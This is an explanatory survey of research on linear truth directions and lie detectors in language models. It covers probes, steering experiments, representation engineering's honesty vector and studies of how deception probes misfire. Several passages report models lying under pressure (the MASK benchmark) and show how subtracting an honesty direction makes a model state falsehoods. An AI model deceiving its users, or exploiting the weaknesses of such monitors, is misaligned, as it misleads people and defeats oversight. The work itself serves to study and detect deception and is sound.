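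Poulis and colleagues repeated the comparison at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same city sentences. A probe trained on affirmative sentences separated true from false affirmative sentences almost perfectly from layer 4. On negated sentences, its AUROC was near zero in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked almost every false sentence above the true ones, but it became accurate in the middle layers. The researchers also measured how much truth-related variation lay along the direction that flips with "not" and how much lay along the one that doesn't.

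| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Flipping direction | General truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% |
| Middle layers | declining | dominant |

Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth. This agrees with the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw in an older model. But it does not hold everywhere. Vicidomini found an almost complete reversal in the middle of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so small models may never finish the rotation.

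### The mass-mean probe

A plot can suggest a direction, but a probe has to choose one. Marks and Tegmark doubted that logistic regression chooses the right one. They proposed classifying with the mass-mean direction instead:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = sigmoid(θ·x)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages for true and false statements. The method involves no optimisation. The data are centred first, so the probe needs no added constant.

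An example shows how logistic regression can miss the truth direction. Suppose again that an activation is a point on graph paper. Truth moves the point one step to the right, and falsehood one step to the left. An irrelevant feature, such as the number of e's in the sentence, also moves it three steps along a diagonal, either up and to the right or down and to the left.

| Statement | Irrelevant feature | Activation | Reading along (2, 0) | Reading along (1, −1) |
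|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | high | (4, 3) | 8 | 1 |
| True | low | (−2, −3) | −4 | 1 |
| False | high | (2, 3) | 4 | −1 |
| False | low | (−4, −3) | −8 | −1 |

The average true point is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0), which lies along the truth axis. Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the points, (1, −1), which scores each point by its first number minus its second. This direction is perpendicular to the diagonal, so the irrelevant feature doesn't affect the score, and it classifies all four statements correctly. But it is 45 degrees away from the truth axis.

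As a classifier, the mass-mean probe does badly here and gets two of the four wrong. Marks and Tegmark corrected this with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the activations vary within each group:

p(x) = sigmoid(θ·Σ⁻¹x)

In the example, the irrelevant feature gives each number a variance of 9 and the pair a covariance of 9. If we add independent noise with variance 1 to each number, Σ has 10 in both diagonal places and 9 in the other two, and Σ⁻¹θ is about (1.05, −0.95), almost the same as the logistic regression direction. They proved that the two directions coincide exactly, given unlimited data, if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance. The corrected probe can therefore classify along Σ⁻¹θ while keeping θ as the estimate of the truth direction.

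They applied the correction only when a probe's test statements came from the same dataset as its training statements. Activations may vary differently across sentences about cities than across sentences about numbers.

### Transfer between sets

Marks and Tegmark trained separate probes on cities, on cities with their negations, on "larger than", on "larger than" with "smaller than", and on the "likely" set. They tested each probe on all the other sets. They also compared mass-mean probes with logistic regression and with CCS, which used each statement and its opposite as a contrast pair.

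Probes transferred better in larger models. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, all three kinds of probe scored above 95% on Spanish translations after training only on number comparisons. Translations and number comparisons share no vocabulary, template or subject, so a cue specific to one of them cannot explain the transfer. Mass-mean probes did worse than the others in LLaMA-2-7B and about as well as them in the two larger models.

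Training on statements together with their opposites also helped. Adding negated statements about cities improved accuracy mainly on negated translations, as expected from SAPLMA's trouble with "not". Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements improved accuracy on sets with different structures, which is harder to explain by vocabulary. This fits the idea that adding opposite statements cancels out a feature whose link with truth reverses between the two sets.

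The probes trained on "likely" were accurate on translations, where truth and probability almost coincide, but some did worse than chance on sets where the two diverge. The other probes often transferred well to negated sets, so they must detect something besides probability.

Asking the model directly was a surprisingly weak alternative to probing. The prompt included a few labelled examples, and the threshold was adjusted so that the model called half the statements true. A probe trained on the test set itself served as an upper reference point.

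### Changing the model's verdict

To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark gave it prompts with two labelled translations and a third for it to label. They shifted its activations at the end of the third translation as the model processed it.

They first scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false activation gave the same probe reading as the average true activation. For a mass-mean probe, the scaled vector is θ itself. They then added the vector when the model processed a false statement, to see whether it moved towards TRUE, and subtracted it for true statements. In one demonstration, the model switched from labelling the claim that the Spanish word "uno" means "floor" as false to labelling it as true.

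The example above shows why the choice of direction matters. Adding the mass-mean vector (2, 0) to the false point (2, 3) gives (4, 3), which is where a true statement with the same irrelevant feature lies. Adding the scaled logistic regression vector (1, −1) gives (3, 2) instead. The probe classifies this point as true, but no statement in the example produces such an activation, and later layers may not process it like a normal true statement.

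To measure the effect, they calculated the average difference P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) in the model's output. Call it PD⁺ for true statements, PD⁻ for false ones, and PD⁻* for false ones after the shift. The normalised indirect effect is

NIE = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

A value of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The formula for making the model call true statements false swaps the roles of true and false statements.

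Figures from an additional experiment, which shifted only layer 10 of LLaMA-13B, give a worked case. Without any shift, the average difference was 0.55 for true statements and −0.45 for false ones. With the mass-mean direction from cities and negated cities, the figure for false statements rose to 0.43. The effect is therefore

(0.43 − (−0.45)) / (0.55 − (−0.45)) = 0.88 / 1.00 = 0.88

The shift closed 88% of the gap. The main experiment shifted all the relevant activations. None of the probes had been trained on translations.

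| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
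| | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Mass-mean beat logistic regression in 14 of 16 comparisons, excluding the "likely" rows, often by a wide margin in the 13B model. The two were close in the 70B model, especially when turning true statements false. Both probes classified translations about equally well, so classification accuracy did not predict the difference.

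Most of that convergence came from logistic regression. Averaged over the four factual training sets, its false-to-true effect rose from 0.20 in the 13B model to 0.58 in the 70B model, while the mass-mean effect rose only from 0.65 to 0.68. A simple difference of averages could therefore already steer the 13B model, and the main change in the 70B model was that the choice of method mattered less.

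In the single-layer experiment, the researchers tried many strengths and kept the most effective. To make the model treat false statements as true with directions from the cities set, logistic regression needed a strength of 15 and mass-mean needed 4, and both reached about the same result (0.23 and 0.25). A greater strength made up for the misalignment in that case, but not when making the model treat true statements as false. There, logistic regression barely brought the model to an even split, while mass-mean produced a confident "false".

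These results show that the directions affect a model's verdict when a prompt asks for one, but they are weaker evidence about whether the model uses them when it writes ordinary text. The results for the 70B model are also harder to interpret because the test sentences were translations, the dataset in which patching had not found the verdict stored over the closing punctuation.

### Results that did not fit

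The "likely" rows are hard to explain. A probe that learned only to recognise probable wording should not be able to change whether the model judges a statement true, yet the mass-mean version had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model, close to the 0.77 of the direction learned from cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the test data may be responsible. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on translations, so pushing the model towards "probable" might also push it towards "true". Negated statements would have separated the two, but the steering test did not include them. Marks and Tegmark list the result as an open question, since the same probes classified true and false statements poorly.

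Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, reused the "likely" set with Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced activations with centroids, which summarise how each part of a network's output responds to small changes in its input. Mass-mean probes trained on centroids from the "likely" set carried over to the factual sets better than probes trained on activations. Walker and colleagues conclude that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement. On some of those sets, truth and probability coincide so closely that better detection of probable wording could also raise the scores.

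Adding "smaller than" number comparisons to the training data made probes more accurate on translations but made their directions less effective for steering. In the 13B model, the mass-mean effect fell from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements and from 0.79 to 0.53 for true ones, but adding negations to the cities data increased every mass-mean effect. In the 70B model, the mass-mean probe trained on cities and negated cities classified poorly, although its direction had the largest false-to-true effect of any. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for either result.

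### One direction or several

Even if pushing a model's activations along one direction changes its verdict, other directions might do the same. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for such directions in five Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models. They asked each model to answer "Yes" or "No" to short statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They then used optimisation to find a vector that would turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements when added, turn "Yes" into "No" for true statements when removed, and leave the model's replies to unrelated instructions much the same.

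To remove a direction given by a vector v of length 1, they subtracted the part of each activation that lies along it:

x′ = x − v(v·x)

They then looked for sets of two to five such vectors at right angles to each other and tested 64 random mixtures from each set. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
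| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Yu and colleagues found that a single direction was enough in every model they tested, including one with only 2 billion parameters. But the larger models had at least five directions that worked, so finding one doesn't show that it is the only one. They conclude that truth has a multidimensional structure.

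They trained the vectors to change a yes-or-no answer and applied them to every token, including the last, where the model chooses its reply. Some of the vectors may therefore represent "answer yes" and have little to do with truth. The vectors worked best between 60% and 75% of the way through the network, where a model may already be preparing its answer. This objection applies less to Marks and Tegmark's directions, which came from plain statements without a question and were applied before the prompt asked for a label. The three datasets that Yu and colleagues used also contained only affirmative sentences, so their single directions might not work on negated ones.

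Vicidomini tested how much of the information one direction captures. For pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", he subtracted one statement's activation from the other's and took the dominant direction of the differences. The table compares its AUROC with that of a full linear probe on held-out pairs in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Statements | Single axis | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
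| 45 pairs of common facts that the model knew | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs mixed from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The model completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly. Vicidomini interprets the gap on the mixed set as a sign that the direction of truth varies with the kind of material. But the gap does not directly measure the number of dimensions, because a linear probe also measures activations along a single direction, only a better chosen one. Part of the probe's advantage may come from the kind of tilt shown in the example with the letter e. The low score on the mixed set still suggests that a direction that works for capitals and chemical symbols may be a poor summary of everything a model treats as true.

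### From "language models" to "at sufficient scale"

The first version of the study, which Marks and Tegmark also presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, used LLaMA-13B. It claimed that language models linearly represent the truth of factual statements, without any condition on model size. It also claimed that mass-mean probes generalise better than other probes and find directions with more influence on a model's output.

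The revision compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and weakened two of these claims. It now says that models represent truth linearly only "at sufficient scale", and that mass-mean probes generalise as well as the other probes rather than better. It kept the claim about influence on the output, which the steering results support well.

The new condition explains why careful researchers had got conflicting results. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes fail on statements containing "not", while Marks and Tegmark found that probes transfer. Both findings can be correct if models develop general representations gradually as they get larger. In this account, a small model represents surface features, a medium-sized one represents something like close association, and a large one represents a more abstract property that applies to many kinds of statement.

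Three models from one family are weak evidence for such a general trend, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their results may not apply to other families. Bao and colleagues provide some independent support. They measured how far apart true and false statements lie at each layer, relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separation peaked clearly at layer 12. In Llama-2-7B, it peaked only for Spanish translations, and the other topics showed little separation at any layer. The two models are almost the same size, so "scale" here probably means overall capability, as the results on negation also suggested. Researchers who studied only the 7B model would have had good reason to doubt that a general truth direction exists.

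It is less clear why training would produce such a direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a mechanism and demonstrate it in a one-layer toy model. They trained the model on text in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. After one false statement, more are likely to follow, so a model that represents the first as false can better predict the rest. Azaria and Mitchell made a similar argument informally in 2023.

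The toy model learned in two phases. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only much later began to separate true from false along a line, which then improved its predictions. Ravfogel and colleagues also report experiments on pretrained language models that are consistent with this mechanism. The order of the phases would fit the effect of scale, because a model has to store many facts before a general truth signal can improve its predictions. But the toy experiments varied the length of training, not the size of the network, so this link remains a conjecture.

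## Did representation engineering produce a lie detector?

Representation engineering produced a detector that reacted to lies in a handful of demonstrations, but later tests showed that it also reacted to much else. In October 2023, Zou and colleagues had chat models process the same true statements while pretending to be an honest or a dishonest person, and extracted a direction from the difference in activations. On new examples, this direction distinguished the two instructions with over 90% accuracy. Levy (2024), in *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, rebuilt the detector and found that it also reacted to fiction, correct computer code and the answer "No".

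### How a reading vector is made

Zou and colleagues call their method linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans, and they call the direction it finds a reading vector. LAT can target a concept in a text, such as truthfulness, or a function the model performs while writing, such as honesty.

For truthfulness, the prompt contains a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The researchers record the activation at the last token, just before the model would reply. They do this for a small set of answers, pair the activations, often at random, and subtract one from the other in each pair.

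For honesty, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. Under both instructions, the reply is the same prewritten true statement from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. The researchers record the activation at each token of the reply and subtract the activation under the dishonest instruction from the one under the honest instruction. Because the reply is the same, whatever depends only on its topic and grammar largely cancels.

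The finished statement is true in both runs, so neither contains a lie. The activations in the middle of a sentence may still differ in a relevant way. After "The atomic number of Hydrogen is", the model should predict a wrong number if it is pretending to be dishonest and the right one if it is pretending to be honest.

The reading vector is the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. Principal component analysis subtracts the average before it looks for variation, which would remove exactly what all the differences have in common. Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every other difference:

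dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation under the honest instruction and hᵢ⁻ is the activation under the dishonest one. Suppose, for illustration, that the instruction moves every activation two steps to the right and irrelevant differences move it half a step up or down.

| Pair | Honest minus dishonest | With alternating signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (−2, −0.5) |
| 2 | (2, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) |
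| 3 | (2, −0.5) | (−2, 0.5) |
| 4 | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |

The differences in the middle column average (2, 0). Subtracting this average leaves only the vertical half steps, so the method would pick the irrelevant direction. The differences in the last column average (0, 0) and vary most from left to right, so the method finds the honesty direction. In this example, that direction is the same as the mass-mean direction between honest and dishonest runs. In practice, the method also scales every difference to length 1.

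The researchers score a new activation h by computing the dot product h·v, where v is the reading vector. Principal component analysis can't determine which end of v stands for honesty, so they use labels to set the sign. They call the procedure unsupervised because the statements need no labels, but the two instructions serve as labels. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

### Reading whether an answer is true

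Zou and colleagues tested truthfulness readings on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, using the chat versions of Llama 2. They compared three ways of choosing an answer.

Standard scoring adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The second method asks the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on seven levels, from "Very low" to "Very high". The levels have evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, and the score is the average of these values, weighted by the probability the model gives each level. If the model gives "High" 60%, "Neutral" 30% and "Low" 10%, the score is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.67, or about 0.33. The last method uses the reading vector.

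| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| Rating prompt | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% |
| Reading vector from science exam questions | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% |
| Reading vector from examples written by the 13B model | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% |
| Reading vector from TruthfulQA's sample questions | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% |

The three sources of training examples were small and quite different but gave similar results, so the vectors are unlikely to have fitted just one dataset. However, tests of TruthfulQA's wording showed that its answers contain clues other than truth.

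Zou and colleagues compared the readings with ordinary prompting on five other question-answering benchmarks, using the same examples for both. The readings did better in 13 of 15 comparisons across the three model sizes. The largest average gains, about 11 points, were on a reading-comprehension test and an elementary science test, but the average gain was below two points on two of the other benchmarks. The researchers warn that a few runs may do much worse than the average. With so few examples, the main difference between them is sometimes a superficial feature, and the method then finds that feature instead.

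### Does the gap mean that the models were dishonest?

Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it thinks is true, so a false answer can come from either a mistaken belief or dishonesty. They attribute the models' low scores under standard evaluation largely to dishonesty, arguing that the models knowingly gave answers that departed from their internal concept of truth.

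The rating prompt is the main reason to doubt this. For the 70B model, it closed 29.3 of the 39.9 points between standard scoring and the best reading vector, without access to activations. For the 13B model, it closed 14.4 of 18.3 points. It is hard to call a model dishonest if it reveals most of its supposedly hidden knowledge when asked directly. For the 7B model, however, the rating prompt closed only 1.2 of 27.9 points. That model's activations may have held information it could not put into words, or it may have been poor at using a seven-level scale.

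The reading vector also depended on a prompt that asked the model to consider the amount of truthfulness. In a similar experiment on how pleasant a situation is, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers left out the corresponding question. So part of the advantage over standard scoring probably comes from asking the model about truth.

Standard scoring, by contrast, measures how probable each ready-made answer is as a continuation, without asking the model what it thinks. A short false text can be more probable than a longer true one, as OPT's probabilities for sentences about the Earth showed. A low score on this test doesn't show that the model asserted anything, so it can't show that the model lied.

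Zou and colleagues' best evidence for a gap between output and internal state comes from prompts in which the user suggests a random rating. With these suggestions, the 13B model's accuracy with the rating prompt fell from 50.3% to 39.5%. The accuracy of an internal reading at the start of the word "truthfulness" in the prompt barely fell, from 56.8% to 56.2%. But the accuracy of the default reading, at the last token, fell from 49.7% to 37.8%, and in the 70B model the accuracy of the reading at "truthfulness" also fell, from 69.5% to 63.1%. The suggestion affected some parts of the computation more than others, but this doesn't show that the model kept a belief and hid it.

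Liu, Casper and colleagues (*Cognitive Dissonance*, 2023) tested the dishonesty explanation on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared a linear probe with the models' own answers on three sets of questions and sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model were. They called a disagreement "deception" only when the probe was confidently right and the model's answer was confidently wrong. Such cases were rare on two of the datasets and common on the third, a set of factual claims called CREAK, but errors by the probe were also common there.

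In many cases the model was overconfident in a wrong answer while the probe was uncertain. The probe's confidence matched its accuracy better than the model's did, which explained much of the probe's advantage. In other cases, the probe and the model did well on different questions. On science questions, GPT-J answered 84.1% correctly and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. If the model had been hiding information that the probe detected, adding the model's answers to the probe's should not have helped. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt per experiment and expect that better prompts would change the results, especially on CREAK. Their models were also much weaker than Llama 2 70B, so the study offers an alternative explanation for the Llama results but does not show which explanation is right.

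Zou and colleagues also suggested that larger models may be less honest, because scores on the rating prompt rose with model size while standard scores did not. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), a team that included several of the same researchers, measured honesty without relying on TruthfulQA, which they describe as mostly a test of accuracy. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model under pressure, for example by having it write a press statement, and count a lie if it contradicts that belief.

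Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This agrees with the 2023 suggestion and is much better evidence for it. Ren and colleagues think that differences in honesty come mostly from design decisions and later training, not from size itself.

### From honesty scores to a lie detector

To build the lie detector, Zou and colleagues computed the honesty reading at each token in the middle 20 layers, where the readings were most accurate, and added them up with the sign reversed:

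lie score at token t = −Σₗ hₜ,ₗ · vₗ

Each layer l has its own reading vector vₗ, which is the same for every token. Summing over layers should even out errors in any one layer, and scoring each token can show which words in a reply trigger the detector.

The accuracy of over 90% measures how well honest instructions can be told apart from dishonest ones on new statements. A probe can do this by detecting any trace of the word "dishonest" in later activations, so the researchers also tried scenarios without such an instruction. They scanned another chat model, Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, as it admitted to copying a friend's homework and as it falsely claimed self-defence after a killing. The false claim showed much more of the pattern associated with dishonesty. But the two replies also differ in subject, and the second is about violence.

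In a longer scenario, the model plays a student who got a D- and has thrown away the teacher's gradebook. Asked what it would tell the teacher, it first answered that it would admit the D-. The user then asked what it would say if it had to avoid a bad grade. It chose a B+, and the lie score rose on the B+.

The score also rose on the honest D-. At that token, the model had given D a probability of 39.8%, C 37.3%, B 11.6% and A 11.3%, which the researchers took as a sign that it had been close to lying. If it had sampled from these probabilities instead of taking the most likely token, it would have claimed a better grade about 60% of the time. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for it only after the score had risen, and they give no comparison with honest statements that raised the score for no apparent reason.

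The detector also reacted to phrases such as "say that I did better" when the model was only discussing lying as an option. A similar detector for immorality reacted to "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues concede that the detector may not reliably track the model's intent, if it has any.

The model told the user that it would give the teacher a false grade, the B+, and openly called this a lie, so its answer to the user could be entirely honest. The same is true of the self-defence claim, because the user had asked what the model would tell the police. These examples show that the detector can react to the content of a deceptive scene, but not that it can catch a model deceiving the person it is talking to. The researchers left a comprehensive evaluation to future work.

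"Representation Engineering" also reports that the detector reacts to hallucinations, false details that a model makes up. This would be useful for finding errors but is a drawback in a lie detector, because you can't tell from a single score whether the model knew a detail was false.

### Making a model more or less honest

If the honesty direction affects what a model writes, adding it to the activations should make the model more honest, and subtracting it should make the model less honest. In one demonstration, a model asked for a fact about the world correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain. With the honesty direction subtracted, it said the highest mountain was in the United States. When the prompt told it to lie, adding the direction restored the correct answer.

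To get a measured result, Zou and colleagues returned to TruthfulQA and standard scoring. They extracted new directions from general instructions, each with "Give a truthful answer" or "Give an untruthful answer" added.

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation addition, a simpler earlier method | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
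| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The contrast vector, which produced the best result, is not a fixed direction. For every input, the researchers run the model with each of the two instructions, subtract one set of activations from the other, and add a quarter of the difference to the model's activations at every third layer in a chosen range:

h′ = h + 0.25 (h⁺ − h⁻)

This takes more than three times the usual computation. LoRRA avoids the extra computation by training small additions to the model's weights that have a similar effect, but it loses some accuracy.

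The reading vector alone raised the 13B model's score by 6.5 points and the 7B model's by only 3.1. The jump from 35.9% to 54.0% with the contrast vector is therefore evidence that truthful and untruthful instructions change activations in a useful way, but it is weak evidence about the particular vectors in the lie detector. The 54.0% is also only slightly above the 50.3% that the rating prompt reached on the same model. Zou and colleagues report that telling the model to be more truthful did not raise the standard score, so the contrast vector did more than the instruction alone.

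Comparing a steered model's statements with its own stated beliefs is a better test of honesty control than TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues found that representation engineering methods improved honesty on MASK, a benchmark that makes this comparison, but left room for improvement. When Herbster and colleagues applied newer steering methods to Llama-3.3-70B, honesty improved most in scenarios about facts the model knew or had just been given, and less in scenarios involving invented statistics.

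### What the public made of it

The Center for AI Safety, which led the project, presented it in an online article headed "Reading the minds of LLMs", in which Zou and colleagues compare the method to an MRI scan. The article describes asking a model to answer truthfully and then with a lie. This description is easier to understand than the actual honesty experiment, in which the model processed the same true statements twice, but it wrongly suggests that the vector came from recorded lies.

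Scott Alexander brought the work to a wide audience with *The Road To Honest AI* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He called the vector a "makeshift lie detector" and wrote that models are lying when they hallucinate, because the internal pattern for honesty goes down whenever they hallucinate. Some readers objected that lying requires knowing the truth and intending to mislead someone. Alexander replied that the research had established both.

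Representation engineering did not produce a lie detector, because the honesty reading would drop in the same way if the vector tracked invention, uncertainty or unusual text. Alexander was more cautious about other concepts. He asked whether adding a power-seeking vector makes a model seek power or only mention power more often, and the same question applies to honesty.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2024) argued in *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering* that Alexander's essay overstated what was new. He thought the method should be compared with an ordinary linear probe, which he expected to read concepts about as well. When Zou and colleagues compared methods for detecting how pleasant a situation is, logistic regression had the highest accuracy, although steering with its direction barely changed what the model wrote. Greenblatt credited their work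 with a clear framework for using simple classifiers to detect behaviour that people care about, and with combining detection and control.

Greenblatt also proposed a different explanation of the honesty vector. It may register that a text contains lying when used as a detector, and when used to control the model, it may make the model treat the preceding conversation as dishonest and continue in the same way, much as examples of lies in a prompt would. Someone monitoring a model would want to know when it is about to lie, which neither effect would indicate. Zou and colleagues' demonstrations are compatible with his account, including the detector's reactions to phrases that only discuss lying.

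Later comparisons supported the view that simple methods are competitive. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested reading vectors and other methods on hundreds of concepts in two Gemma models. Prompting steered the models better than any method that changed activations, and the difference between average activations was among the best methods for detecting a concept. However, the results apply only loosely to honesty vectors made from opposite instructions, because the benchmark used concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge and paired activations at random.

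### What else sets the detector off

Zou and colleagues had shown that the detector could react to lies. Levy tested its specificity, meaning how often it did not flag a lie when there was none. He trained his version on the same kind of honest and dishonest instructions, using Azaria and Mitchell's statements and the chat model Mistral-7B. He learned a weight for each layer from examples instead of summing the layers. GPT-4 wrote most of the test requests.

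| What Mistral-7B was asked for | How the detector reacted |
|---|---|
| A fact or a lie about a subject | It separated them well |
| Facts about invented things, such as the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion" | It flagged the made-up answers |
| Stories, compared with factual essays | It flagged the stories much more strongly |
| Code and simple reasoning | It often flagged correct answers |
| Personal opinions | It mostly stayed quiet, but flagged statements of having no preference |
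| Questions whose correct answer is "no" | It tended to flag the correct answer |

On a scale from 0 for dishonest to 1 for honest, about three quarters of the tokens in requested lies scored below 0.1, and about three quarters of those in requested facts scored above 0.8. The test of invented things had 143 questions with real answers and 143 without. The scores separated the two groups less well when Levy kept only questions such as who wrote or painted something, which sound less like an invitation to write fantasy. The test of stories was small, with 20 requests for fiction and 20 for factual writing.

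Trivial changes of wording could set the detector off. Code that prints "hello world" ten times barely triggered it, but code that prints "do as i say" ten times did. Its reaction to a subtraction problem about dollars changed when Levy replaced the dollars with a made-up currency. Levy suggests that the detector reacts whenever a model does something other than recall facts, which would fit its training on statements of familiar facts. Levy confirmed the detector's reaction to "No" by forcing the model to answer the same question with "Yes" and then with "No". This reaction resembles SAPLMA's trouble with negation.

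Levy then tried to teach the detector to ignore fiction by adding pairs in which a story replaced the honest statement. The reading-vector method and the mass-mean direction both failed on this mixture, probably because the many obvious differences between stories and lies obscured the difference in honesty. Logistic regression did learn to ignore fiction while still separating facts from lies, but it still flagged correct code and reasoning. Anyone using the detector would therefore have to collect honest examples of every kind of text it might be used on.

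The result also depended on the model. On Phi-3, the detector rarely flagged fiction or code, but it also missed hallucinations. On Wizard-Vicuna 7B, it flagged code and reasoning and could not tell made-up answers from real ones. Levy reported most results as plots, without overall accuracy figures, so the study shows more clearly which kinds of text cause false alarms than how often they occur. Even a modest rate of false alarms is a serious problem for monitoring, because most of what a chat model writes is neither a lie nor a recalled fact.

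A more recent test had the same problem. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, again pairing the same statements with honest and dishonest instructions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception, and the choice of statements explained only 2.5%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, whatever the statement is about. But they would have seen the same result if each probe had learned any other difference between its two instructions, and they acknowledge that they have not ruled out effects of the wording.

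A probe trained with the standard instructions, which closely follow Zou and colleagues' wording, still flagged much harmless fiction. On MASK questions about facts the model knew, its AUROC was 0.374, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model chose the truth over loyalty to Boeing, and the probe flagged its answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe treats honesty as a violation when the role calls for a lie.

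## Do truth directions carry over to other tasks, subjects and wordings?

Truth directions usually carry over between short factual statements, and often between tasks that need the same skill. They carry over poorly to tasks that need a different skill, to longer conversations and sometimes even to another exam in the same subject. Some researchers conclude that models have many separate truth directions. Others reply that a probe trained on one dataset can fail elsewhere even if the model has a general truth direction, because the probe may learn a mixture of that direction and features specific to the dataset. Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

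### Training on many datasets at once

Marks and Tegmark had found good transfer between sets of simple statements in larger models. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether this transfer extends to ordinary language tasks. The hyperplane in the title is the flat boundary where a linear probe switches from "false" to "true".

The first test followed the usual practice of training on TruthfulQA alone. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a linear probe classified 82.3% of the held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly but only 54.4% of the answers in eight other datasets, where guessing would get 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was right gave 63% accuracy on both. The probe's drop in accuracy is not surprising, since TruthfulQA's true and false answers differ in wording.

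The researchers then collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They trained a probe on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested it on the other eight, which covered the remaining three tasks: answering questions from memory, summarising and completing a text. The probe's input was the outputs of several attention heads, joined into one long list. The table shows average accuracy on the unseen tasks.

| Model | Asking the model | Probability of the answer | Logistic regression probe | Mass-mean probe |
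|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 64.8% | 60.9% | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 72.7% | 66.1% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.1% | 64.3% | 72.2% | 77.1% |

Training the probes on more tasks generally raised their accuracy, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The probes trained on Llama 2 7B Chat also scored about five points higher, without retraining, on a copy of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned to judge truth.

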